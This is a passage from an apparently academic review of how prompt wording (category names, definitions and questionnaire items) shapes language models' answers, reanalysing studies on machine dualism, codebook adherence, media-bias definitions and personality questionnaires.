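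The gaps of 0.07 and 0.06 still describe what GPT-3 did with these sentences. But each control compares only two or three distinct prompts, so a significance test based on 80 observations is an example of the pseudoreplication Zhicheng Lin warns about.

### GPT-3.5 and the word "thought"

The newer model, text-davinci-003, belongs to the GPT-3.5 family. Berent and Sansiveri expected a more powerful learner to show a stronger dualist bias, and text-davinci-003 did so on the full prompt.

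| Version | Thoughts | Emotions and actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: trait and category | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 2: category only, "this" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3: category only, "a" | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4: trait only, restated | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 5: trait only, "this" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The most informative comparison is between Versions 1 and 4, which describe the same traits with and without the category word. Emotions and actions scored 0.88 in both. Without the word "thought", GPT-3.5 generally answered that abilities such as distinguishing right from wrong would show up in a scan, but their score fell from 0.68 to 0.05 when the prompt called them thoughts. Berent and Sansiveri agree that the explicit label was the main cause of the large gap.

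The category's share of the effect is harder to estimate because the two controls gave opposite results. With "a thought" (Version 3), the gap was even larger than in Version 1, so adding the trait weakened the effect. A researcher who ran only this control would conclude that the category explains all of the effect. With "this thought" (Version 2), the gap almost disappeared because the model answered "no" to nearly everything, which would suggest that the category explains only about 2 per cent.

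Berent and Sansiveri attribute the difference to the model's trouble with the word "this". That doesn't fit Version 1, which also contains "this thought" and has a large gap. In Version 2, "this thought" has nothing to refer to because the opening sentence is missing, so "no" may have been a reasonable reply. In Version 5, however, "this" refers to a stated trait, and the model still answered "no" every time. The safest conclusion is that Version 2 is a poor control for this model. Deleting an item can leave behind a sentence that no longer makes sense, and the score then changes because of that sentence as well as the missing item.

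GPT-3.5's answers did depend on the traits when no category word was present. In Version 4, the standard deviation across the forty thoughts was about 0.43, close to the 0.47 that would result from a flat "yes" to 68 per cent of them and a flat "no" to the rest. Its answers also correlated with those of the human participants at .47 across the 80 traits.

Some of that correlation is bound to come from the difference between thoughts and everything else, which people and model share. The published statistics are enough to remove it. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between human and model answers, and $r_{xg}$ and $r_{yg}$ are the correlations of each with trait type, the correlation within trait types is

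$$r_{xy\cdot g}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Each correlation with trait type follows from the reported $t$ as $t/\sqrt{t^2+78}$, which gives .55 for people and .26 for GPT-3.5. The correlation within types is then .40. So GPT-3.5 and the human participants tended to agree about which thoughts were more likely to show up, and the category word can't explain that. The same calculation for GPT-3 on Version 5 reduces a correlation of .30 to .16, which is not distinguishable from zero with 80 traits. (The comparison for GPT-3.5 is slightly uneven, since people read Version 5 and the model Version 4. Its answers to Version 5 had no variation to correlate.)

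Berent and Sansiveri attribute the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to the newer model's greater ability to learn from text. But text-davinci-003 was also instruction-tuned, which can push a model's answers toward "yes" or "no" where a base model's stay near 0.5. The study compared only two models, which differ in both respects, so it can't separate the two explanations.

### The afterlife questions

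A low score for thoughts might have nothing to do with dualism, so in a further experiment GPT-3.5 answered questions about the same traits after death. When told to assume that an afterlife exists, people show the reverse pattern on these questions, rating thoughts as more likely to persist than emotions and actions. The difference was 0.13 in a new sample of 20 people given this instruction and 0.03 in another 20 without it.

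The five versions followed the same plan. Version 1 asked whether John will "still be able to have this thought after he dies", while Version 3 asked only about "a thought". GPT-3.5 answered "no" to every question (mean 0.00, standard deviation 0.00). It still answered "no" in a sixth version, which told it to suppose that people continue to exist in some capacity after death.

Berent and Sansiveri see this as consistent with dualism in one respect, because the model no longer rated thoughts below the other traits. They suggest that it had learned two conflicting biases, a dualist one and a separate belief that life ends at death, and note that people can hold both too. In the preprint's abstract, they call GPT-3.5's dualism "full-blown". In the published version, they more cautiously call it "stronger" than GPT-3's and describe the overall evidence as mixed.

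This result gives only limited support even to the cautious version, because when every score is zero, thoughts can't score lower than emotions, whatever associations the model has. GPT-3.5 also gave all zeros on Version 5 of the brain-scan question, and Berent and Sansiveri attributed those zeros to the wording. The afterlife questions show that GPT-3.5 wasn't simply inclined to say "yes", but they don't independently test whether the category effect reflects dualism.

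### Later studies and the missing comparison

Nobody seems to have repeated the brain-scan experiment on newer models. Berent and Sansiveri left out GPT-4 because its token probabilities were not available at the time. Researchers can now work around this by asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers, as Contreras did with personality items.

*Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind* is close in subject, but its design has no separate label or definition condition. It combined 65 statements about mental capacities with 16 agents, including humans, animals, machines and supernatural beings, and collected 178 ratings of each of the 1,040 combinations. It put the statements, in their original wording, into one fixed template. Some statements are nearly category names ("can have emotions") and others are instances ("can experience joy"). These two example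 statements had almost equal loadings on the same factor (0.932 and 0.928), which means their ratings tended to rise and fall together. Loadings don't show whether the general statement received higher ratings than the specific one, so this is only a hint about what a proper comparison would find.

Research on judging personality from text has come nearer to using all three levels. In *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*, Ganesan, Lal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 estimate the Big Five traits of social media users from their posts. They tried a basic prompt and prompts that contained either a textbook description of the trait, a list of words, or questionnaire items. According to a review by Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, the F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) ranged from about 0.3 to 0.56.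 An older statistical model did better than GPT-3 except in some cases where the prompt contained questionnaire items.

That result favours items, but for a different purpose. GPT-3 used the items as a guide to what to look for in someone else's posts, and the users' own trait scores served as the right answers. A prompt can work better for this task by giving the model more useful clues. A researcher testing whether wording has distorted a model's answer about itself or about a category wants to rule out those extra clues.

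Di Cursi and colleagues compared two prompts on GPT-4 and four small open models. The simple prompt named the trait, and the enriched one added a description, cues from the IPIP and a list of adjectives. The enriched prompt produced fewer invalid answers but made the models more inclined to say that a trait was present. Because the additions were made together, the experiment can't show whether the description or the item content caused the shift.

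Three other studies each compared two levels. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate the writers of letters with and without a description of the trait, and placed the task both before and after the letter to separate the effect of order from the effect of the description. Di Cursi and colleagues report that prompts with the description worked best. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025) and *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) asked models for both trait scores and answers to each item of a ten-item questionnaire, based on the same conversations.

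| Study | What the model judged | Name | Definition | Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berent and Sansiveri | Traits in a brain scan | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Machine Theory of Mind* | Mental capacities of 16 agents | No | No | Yes |
| Ganesan and colleagues | Authors of posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | Authors of texts | Yes | Only with items | Only with definitions |
| *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* | Letter writers | Yes | Yes | No |
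| The two studies of conversations | Speakers | Yes | No | Yes |

No known study has therefore made the full comparison, using the item, the definition and the name each as the question itself, for the same constructs and with everything else held constant. The brain-scan material would be a convenient starting point. A definition prompt could ask whether "a mental state in which John knows or judges something" will show up, with and without the word "thought". If GPT-3.5's low scores returned with the definition alone, the model would be responding to the idea of a thought. If they returned only when the word was included, it would be responding to a label prior.

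## What a model takes from a category name and what from a definition

In the brain-scan experiments, GPT-3.5 answered very differently once a prompt contained the word "thought", although the prompt didn't explain what counts as a thought. The model could only draw on what it had learned about the word in training. All label prompts are short but not neutral, because the model fills in the rest of the construct from its training.

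A researcher who gives a model only a construct's name can't tell which parts of the construct the model has taken into account. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, calls this definitional opacity. A model's label prior is what it associates with a name before anyone defines it. A label prior does no harm if it matches the researcher's meaning, but researchers often disagree about what a name means.

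Some researchers, for example, restrict toxicity to attacks on people's identity, while others include any disruptive behaviour in an online game. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and used software to measure how close each explanation was to the definitions behind six datasets. The models then classified comments given only the name of the task. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to classify that dataset more accurately. The partial correlation was .41 across 54 model-dataset pairs, after removing average differences between datasets. Its 95 per cent interval is wide (.15 to .62), but the result suggests that models associate somewhat different concepts with the same word.

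Technical names are a particular worry because a model may have seen them mostly in informal use. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) had models look for psychological constructs in people's writing. One was "meaning making", which they define as reporting a positive change that resulted from a negative event. They tried replacing that name with "positive benefit" or "reappraisal", and replacing "negative core beliefs" with "negative assumptions" or "general negative beliefs". The original name worked best in both cases, so a plainer name isn't automatically safer. "Reappraisal" is also the name of a separate construct in emotion research, so a new name can easily refer to a different construct.

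### Adding a definition to the name

To find out what a definition contributes, researchers can run the task with category names alone and then add the definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* with three collections of political texts that people had already coded. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) data are news reports of protests in the United States, in eight categories such as "rally" and "march". BFRS contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, in 12 categories. The Manifesto data are sentences from party platforms, in 49 policy categories. The scores below are F1 scores on test data, weighted by category size.

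| Model and dataset | Names only | Names and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CCC | .665 | .658 |
| Mistral-7B, BFRS | .449 | .548 |
| Mistral-7B, Manifesto | .394 | .404 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, CCC | .664 | .652 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, BFRS | .591 | .704 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Manifesto | .443 | .485 |

The definitions clearly helped on BFRS but not on the protest reports. "Definition" here means the whole codebook entry, including any clarifications and examples, so the gain on BFRS may have come from those rather than from the definition itself.

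Definitions should matter most where the coding rule departs from the ordinary meaning of the name. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a scheme for coding political events. An activist announcing a hunger strike is coded "threaten", carrying it out is coded "protest", and ending it is coded "yield". A coder could not infer these rules from the names. On the scheme's 15 detailed categories, four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged an F1 of .457 with names alone, .574 with short definitions and .633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. When the same answers were reduced to cooperation versus conflict, the average was .893 with names alone and .914 with the fullest codebook.

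Even with newer models, a gain from definitions can be hard to establish. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max on 263 comments by students who had searched program code for security flaws. The models had to mark nine features, such as whether a comment mentioned a line number. Average agreement with the human coders, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect), was .37 when the prompt gave the names of the features and .42 when it gave definitions. Agreement fell to .35 when the prompt added other people's coded comments as examples, and returned to .42 when it also explained some contrasting cases.

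Camporese and colleagues set a significance threshold of .017 to allow for several comparisons. The step from names to definitions did not meet it ($p$ = .037), although they describe it in a table caption as the only significant difference. The last step did meet it ($p$ = .004). The definition prompt also included an example for each feature, so even a reliable gain could not have been attributed to the definitions alone.

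A small change in average accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. In the toxicity experiments, adding the correct definition raised mean accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent but changed 11.3 per cent of the answers. Each comment had only two possible labels, so every change either corrected an error or introduced one. The figures imply that roughly 6.5 per cent of answers went from wrong to right and 4.8 per cent from right to wrong.

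Even when few individual answers change, the result has two opposite explanations. The model's label prior may already match the definition, or the model may have answered from the name without using the definition. No amount of data can distinguish these explanations as long as the names and definitions imply the same answers.

### Giving each definition to the wrong name

Mishra and colleagues separated the effect of a category's name from that of its definition by making the two conflict. For example, a prompt might attach the definition of a rally to the name "march", and the text might describe a rally. The model should answer "march" if it follows the definition and "rally" if it goes by the name. Definition adherence is the extent to which a model's answers follow the definition in such a conflict.

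In general, a codebook consists of pairs $(\ell_j, d_j)$, where $\ell_j$ is the name of category $j$ and $d_j$ its definition. The altered codebook is

$$\mathcal{D}_\pi=\{(\ell_{\pi(j)},d_j): j=1,\dots,J\},\qquad \pi(j)\neq j \text{ for every } j.$$

The function $\pi$ shuffles the names so that no definition keeps its original name. For a text that human coders placed in category $j$, the answer $\ell_{\pi(j)}$ matches the supplied definition and $\ell_j$ matches the original label. The model can also choose another label or give an answer that isn't on the list.

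Mistral-7B coded 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten different shuffles, without worked examples. The table shows its average results in per cent. As a rough benchmark, the last column, which is not in the original article, gives the share of answers that would match the supplied definition by chance if the model spread its valid answers other than the original label evenly over the remaining categories.

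| Dataset | Original label | Supplied definition | Another label | Invalid | Accidental matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 55.8 | 10.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| BFRS | 20.9 | 12.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Manifesto | 30.3 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.6 | 1.3 |

The original label beat the supplied definition on every dataset. Definition adherence was higher than the benchmark each time, so the definitions probably had some influence, but not much. (Real errors cluster in similar categories, which makes the benchmark only approximate.)

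The definitions may have affected the model's answers even where it didn't follow them. On the protest reports, it probably came close to ignoring them, because its 55.8 per cent agreement with the original labels isn't far below its usual F1 of about .64. On BFRS, its usual F1 was about .55, yet only 20.9 per cent of its answers matched the original labels after the shuffle, and about two-thirds matched neither the label nor the definition. F1 and percentage agreement are different measures, but a gap this large suggests that the wrong definitions disrupted the model's coding without giving it a new rule to follow.

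The larger Llama-3.3-70B also followed the original label more often than the supplied definition, by 57.0 to 24.5 per cent on CCC, 45.0 to 24.5 on BFRS and 49.5 to 0.0 on Manifesto. These figures come from 200 texts per dataset and a single shuffle, so they are much less precise than those for Mistral-7B.

Further training on human-coded texts made the models more accurate but hardly more likely to follow the definitions they were given. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset, using the normal codings, and repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Adherence to the supplied definitions fell for both models on CCC and rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2.0 points. Scores with the correct codebook also improved in all six cases. High agreement with human coders is therefore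 poor evidence that a model applies the written definitions.

Worked examples had a far stronger effect. When every definition had a new name but the examples in the prompt still used the old ones, Mistral-7B's F1 under the new scheme was only .02 to .03. F1 rose to between .49 and .70 when the examples used the new names too. The model could evidently use familiar names in unfamiliar ways, but a written definition was rarely enough to make it do so.

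The percentages above come from small or older open models and may not describe today's leading ones. Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3.3-70B from 2024, and both are far behind current systems. Anglin and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.4, but they did not put names and definitions in conflict.

The test also requires careful editing. He et al. reassigned the names in their political codebook and found low scores, but they point out that the instructions, some definitions and the examples of answer format still used the old names. Because the prompt contradicted itself, the low scores can't show that the familiar meaning of the names caused the errors.

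### An apparent exception

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, ran a similar test and concluded that models generally prioritize the explicit definitions in a prompt. In their opening example, LLaMA-3 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The correct answer was "neutral", and in every arrangement of the three definitions, the model chose whichever name had the definition of "neutral" attached.

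Their overall results are less clear, and they write in their abstract that models often fall back on what they learned in training. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The second figure in each cell is the average over all the incorrect arrangements.

| Model | Sentence pairs | Well-being posts | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
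| GPT-4 | .83 → .74 | .35 → .17 | .42 → .27 |
| LLaMA-3 | .42 → .34 | .20 → .15 | .21 → .17 |
| Phi-3 | .24 → .23 | .32 → .11 | .20 → .06 |
| Mistral-7B | .51 → .48 | .10 → .07 | .05 → .05 |

Mohammadi and colleagues appear to score answers against the datasets' original labels, because they describe LLaMA-3's answer as a misclassification when it follows a swapped definition. On that scoring, a model that always followed the definitions would do far worse than any of these. Three labels can be arranged incorrectly in five ways. Three of the five leave one name with its own definition, so a perfect follower would match a third of the original labels, for an MCC of 0. The other two move every definition, so it would match none, for an MCC of −0.5. The average is

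$$\frac{3\times 0+2\times(-0.5)}{5}=-0.2.$$

GPT-4 scored .74 on the sentence pairs, so it must have kept the names' usual meanings in most cases. The larger relative drops on well-being posts and hate speech suggest that definitions had more influence where the categories were less familiar or harder to apply.

The two studies therefore differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers, and Mistral-7B largely ignored swapped definitions in both. The remaining differences could have several causes. Telling entailment from contradiction is a standard task with three well-known answers, whereas a party platform must be sorted into one of 49 categories. Mohammadi and colleagues also included GPT-4, a much stronger model than Mistral-7B, and in many of their incorrect arrangements they left some names with the right definition, which Mishra and colleagues never did.

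In a second experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues made the definitions false, such as by defining "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. LLaMA-3's score on the sentence pairs fell from .36 to .08, a much larger drop than swapping caused. This is possibly because a swapped prompt still contains every correct definition, so a model can match each one to its usual name, which it can't do with false definitions. GPT-4 identified the inconsistency and declined to answer. Researchers running such tests should count refusals separately, since a refusal shows neither adherence to the definition nor reliance on the name.

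### Definitions that move the boundary of a name

When psychologists redefine a familiar name, they usually narrow or broaden its meaning and rarely reverse it. Models seem much more likely to follow a definition that narrows or broadens the usual meaning than one that reverses it.

Casanova and colleagues replaced each dataset's definition of toxicity with definitions from other datasets. The two narrowest definitions, which require an attack on someone's race, religion, gender or similar trait, made models flag too few comments, by about 7 and 12 percentage points. The two broadest made them flag too many, by about 9 and 13 points. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent, so it could not be used to detect that a definition didn't match the data.

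The cleanest evidence comes from research on media bias. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) wrote three definitions for each of four category names (linguistic, gender, political and context bias), based on different concepts in the literature. "Linguistic bias", for example, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels for people. They matched the definitions for length, register and number of examples, which removes several differences that usually complicate comparisons of prompts. They also wrote a longer version of each definition that added explanation without changing the concept.

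Each of 354 Americans rated six news articles for bias on a six-point scale, using one definition per name. Four models rated all 300 articles using all 24 definitions. The table shows the largest difference in mean rating between any two definitions with the same name.

| Raters | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
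| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The definition mattered more to the models than to the people in all but one case. The exception, Llama on gender bias, rated nearly every article at the bottom of the scale, which left no room for a difference. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task whatever the definition says, while models take the wording more literally. This is almost the reverse of what the reassigned definitions showed, but the tasks are very different. Here the model gave a rating based on a name and definition that fit together, whereas with the reassigned definitions it had to answer with a word whose usual meaning was wrong.

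Extra length made little difference. For people, it raised ratings only for linguistic bias, from 3.24 to 3.50, and for Claude it had no detectable effect. GPT-4o showed two very small effects, while Qwen and Llama showed slightly larger ones, not always in the same direction. So, at least for the stronger models, if a short and a long definition produce different results, the cause is more likely to be a change of concept than the additional words.

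The study has no condition with the name alone, so it can't measure the label prior. Such a condition would be easy to add. If a model's ratings for the bare name "linguistic bias" resembled its ratings for slanted word choice, article by article, that would suggest it assumes slanted word choice by default rather than either of the other two concepts.

Rewording a definition without changing which texts it covers seems to matter much less, at least for simple constructs. Anglin and colleagues wrote four definitions of gratitude, from "the feeling of being thankful" to a long sentence about gifts and fortunate events. With GPT-5.4, the average F1 of prompts using each definition was the same to two decimal places. For negative core beliefs, by contrast, a rule changed which texts qualified by excluding negative statements about particular individuals. It lowered recall by .13 and raised precision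 by .11.

Their main result is harder to interpret. They assembled 50 prompts per construct by randomly combining versions of the context, task, definition and coding rules. For negative core beliefs, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of .83 on new texts with the best prompt and .55 with the worst. The gap was smaller for gratitude (.87 against .77) and for meaning making (.87 against .81). Every prompt included a definition, and its wording varied along with the other parts of the prompt, so none of these gaps measures the difference between a label prompt and a definition prompt.

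### Why agreement may mean that the definition was ignored

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found that one model could classify well from definitions alone but scored about the same without them when it had the category names. They studied small models that do not write text but return a probability for each option in a list, where every option has a name and a definition. The model's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks was nearly the same with and without the definitions (.856 and .849). When they replaced the names with A and B, so that only the definitions carried information, its accuracy was still .797.

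They then built a task from invented customer-support tickets in which only the definitions gave the rule for choosing between "escalate" and "hold". Replacing these names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The original names didn't contradict the definitions, but their everyday meanings still lowered accuracy.

One model, VON, was unaffected because its software never passes it the category names. When Azizi and colleagues changed the software to include them, VON's accuracy fell from .851 to .228 when a name contradicted its definition. When they removed the names from the input of three affected models, the effect disappeared. Since they changed nothing else, the names must have caused it. All four models have fewer than half a billion parameters, but they found the same tendency in ordinary language models of up to 7 billion parameters when they compared the probabilities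 of the option names.

The same logic applies when a model rates itself on a psychological trait, except that nobody knows the correct answer. The invented name from the earlier design ("torvelness") replaces A and B. Suppose a model scores 4.6 on the bare label "conscientiousness" (all the scores are invented). The scores from the other two prompts then show what the definition contributes.

| Name alone | Name and definition | Invented name and definition | Likely reading |
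|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | The label prior and the definition lead to the same answer |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | The model answers from the name and ignores the definition |
| 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | The definition replaces the label prior |
| 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | Both have an effect |

A researcher who ran only the first two prompts could not tell the first row from the second, because the label and the definition agree perfectly in both rows. Even the first row must be checked against the model's default answer.

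Reassigned definitions also work with ratings, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose the model scores 4.6 for conscientiousness and 2.2 for neuroticism when each name has its own definition, and 3.0 for the name "conscientiousness" with the definition of neuroticism. The score has moved two-thirds of the way from 4.6 to 2.2, which could mean that the definition gets two-thirds of the weight. But 3.0 is also the middle of the scale, so the model might be defaulting to the midpoint because the name and definition conflict. The opposite swap can distinguish these explanations. "Neuroticism" with the definition of conscientiousness should score about 3.8 under the first and 3.0 under the second.

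A difference between label and definition prompts is easier to interpret than agreement, but it can still have several causes. The model may understand the name differently from the researcher, which is worth knowing before anyone uses the label as a short substitute for a questionnaire. The difference may also come from the definition's tone or polarity, or from ordinary instability. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook entries, leaving every name and definition intact, 21.2 per cent of their models' answers changed. If a label and a definition produce different answers in a fifth of cases, the difference may therefore be no larger than the effect of reordering a codebook.

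## What a full questionnaire item gives away

A label prompt contains the construct's name. An ordinary item usually doesn't, but its wording may let a model infer it. For example, "Has a forgiving nature", from the Big Five Inventory (BFI), is plainly about agreeableness, because people often describe agreeable people as forgiving. Such wording is called a construct cue. The model may also have been trained on the item, perhaps alongside its scoring key, which is called contamination. Both can let a model identify what an item measures, but they need different remedies, and either can occur without the other. A newly written item, for instance, can still contain an obvious cue.

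If a model recognises the construct, it can answer about the trait rather than the behaviour in the item. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, so a chatbot that recognises agreeableness will probably give itself a high score. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) treats it as a key problem for personality tests of models. Salecha and colleagues found that models' scores became more desirable when a prompt contained more items. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) interprets this as a sign that models infer from the items that they are being assessed.

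### Recognising the construct from the wording

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues tested eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS). They used the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40 and PVQ-21), which covers Schwartz's ten values, and the 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory (BFI).

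The study also needed text that was related to the same constructs but did not come from a questionnaire. This text came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, with five possible replies to each. For the dataset, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in the PVQ-21 and BFI-10. A reply was tagged with a construct if its ratings correlated at least .30 with people's scores on that construct. One reply tagged with agreeableness is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and none of its words point to the trait.

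In the recognition test, Song and colleagues gave a model one item with the name and definition of one construct, and asked whether the item measured that construct. They left out GPT-OSS-20B, which often returned no answer. They then repeated the matching with a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The encoder matched each item to the closest definition.

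| Text | Recognition by models (F1) | Matched by encoder | Encoder guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | .69 | 77.5% | 10% |
| PVQ-21 | .72 | 81.0% | 10% |
| BFI-44 | .83 | 77.3% | 20% |
| BFI-10 | .80 | 80.0% | 20% |
| Value Portrait, values | .09 (with traits) | 11.2% | 10% |
| Value Portrait, traits | .09 (with values) | 25.6% | 20% |

The encoder doesn't rate itself and has no profile to maintain, so it must have matched the items by their wording alone. Four other encoders showed the same contrast between questionnaire items and replies.

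The F1 scores are not quite comparable because the tags in Value Portrait are rare. A model that always answered "yes" would score about .33 on the BFI-44, .18 on the PVQ-40 and .12 on the replies. The models still scored far above this baseline on the items, but no better than it on the replies.

Some of the tags are probably wrong, which is a more serious problem. Each reply had about 46 ratings, and a correlation based on 46 people will exceed .30 by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With 520 replies and 15 constructs there are 7,800 correlations, so chance alone would produce about 170 tags, and the dataset has 514. Nobody asked people to do the recognition test on the replies either. The models may have failed partly because many replies express their tagged construct only faintly, if at all.

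### Do the answers match the replies?

To get a profile from the replies, Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of each reply given its query and averaged the results for each construct. They then ranked the constructs and compared this ranking with those from the questionnaires. The long and short questionnaires agreed well with each other, with average rank correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. The replies agreed much less with any of the four questionnaires (.11 to .31).

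The questionnaire answers also clustered by construct. Eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores that the constructs explain, averaged .53 on the PVQ-40 and .49 on the BFI-44, where a random grouping of the items would give .23 and .09. For the replies, eta-squared was no higher than chance. Song and colleagues conclude that the consistency of questionnaire answers comes largely from recognisable wording and is poor evidence of a stable disposition.

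One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that the log-probability of a reply drops with every word added, so length can easily outweigh any preference for a construct. Averaging over tokens to correct for this changed the correlation with the PVQ-40 from .31 to −.04. The gap between questionnaires and replies remained, but the exact figure depends on the scoring.

Second, the replies are a weak measure for people too. People tended to identify with replies that suited their questionnaire profile, but the partial correlations were only .06 for values and .03 for traits. Their ratings clustered by value slightly more than chance and did not reliably cluster by trait. If the replies show no clear trait structure in people, its absence in language models is not much evidence about the models.

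In a further experiment, seven of the models were told to answer as a member of a group, such as men, people over 80 or left-wing people. The experiment compared the change in their values with real group differences among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Similarity averaged .60 for the PVQ-40 and .47 for the PVQ-21, but −.03 for the replies. The questionnaire shifts were also more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of each profile, which looks more like stereotyping the groups than simulating their members.

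The average of −.03 combines large positive and negative values. For the replies, the similarity was −.69 for the right-wing persona and +.65 for the left-wing one, and −.59 for the male persona and +.62 for the female one. Men and women necessarily differ from the overall average in opposite directions, and left- and right-wing people roughly do too. One would therefore expect these figures if both personas in a pair had changed the reply probabilities in much the same way. The models may have reacted to the presence of a persona and hardly to which persona it was.

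### Rewriting the items to hide the construct

The recognition test shows that models can identify the construct, but not whether recognising it affects their answers. To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44, replacing trait words with concrete behaviour while keeping the intended construct, the answer options and the scoring direction.

| Trait | Original BFI item | Rewritten item |
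|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (reverse-scored) | is reserved | lets others do most of the talking at gatherings |
| Conscientiousness (reverse-scored) | tends to be disorganized | hunts for keys, chargers, and paperwork nearly every morning |
| Neuroticism | gets nervous easily | feels their heart race when the phone rings from an unknown number |

The new items are called "cue-reduced" because an item needs some trace of its construct to measure it. All eight models answered both sets.

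| | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by encoder | 77.3% | 47.7% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Recognition by models (F1) | .85 | .68 | .70 | .63 |
| Variation explained by construct | .49 | .24 | .53 | .43 |
| The same, expected by chance | .09 | .09 | .23 | .23 |
| Rank correlation with replies | .26 | .46 | .31 | .42 |

On the BFI-44, the answers became less consistent in all eight models, and the part of eta-squared above chance fell by more than 60 per cent. On the PVQ-40, it fell by about a third, in only five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant ($p$ = .078). Song and colleagues therefore call the evidence strong for the BFI-44 and suggestive for the PVQ-40.

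The rewriting hid the constructs from the encoder much better than from the models. For the values, the models' recognition score fell only slightly, from .70 to .63, which may be why their answers changed less there. The small drop also means that nobody can tell whether the remaining consistency came from leftover cues or from a real tendency in the model.

Agreement with the replies improved on both questionnaires, as we would expect if the cues had been distorting the original answers. But the original and rewritten versions still ranked the constructs similarly, with correlations of .65 for traits and .72 for values. The long and short versions of the original questionnaires correlated at .77 for traits and .74 for values, so hiding the construct changed the ranking of values only slightly more than using the short form did.

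The new items are also longer and far more specific than the old ones, which complicates the cue explanation. A language model doesn't hunt for keys or have a racing heart, so it may reject one item because it mentions keys and accept another because it is about conversation. Its answers would then be less consistent even if cues had no effect. Human answers to the rewritten items would have shown whether they still measure the same traits, but Song and colleagues report none. A third version could serve as a control if it were equally concrete but kept the trait word, such as "is disorganized and hunts for keys, chargers and paperwork nearly every morning". If answers to this version were as consistent as answers to the original items, the trait word would be responsible for the consistency.

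A comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions avoids part of this difficulty, because both models in each pair answered the same items. Instruction tuning raised eta-squared on the original PVQ-40 from .42 to .61 on average, but left it at .45 on the rewritten items. This fits the idea that tuning teaches a model to respond to values it can recognise. The effect went the same way in all four pairs, but the $p$ value was still .0625, the lowest possible with so few pairs. The BFI-44 showed no such pattern.

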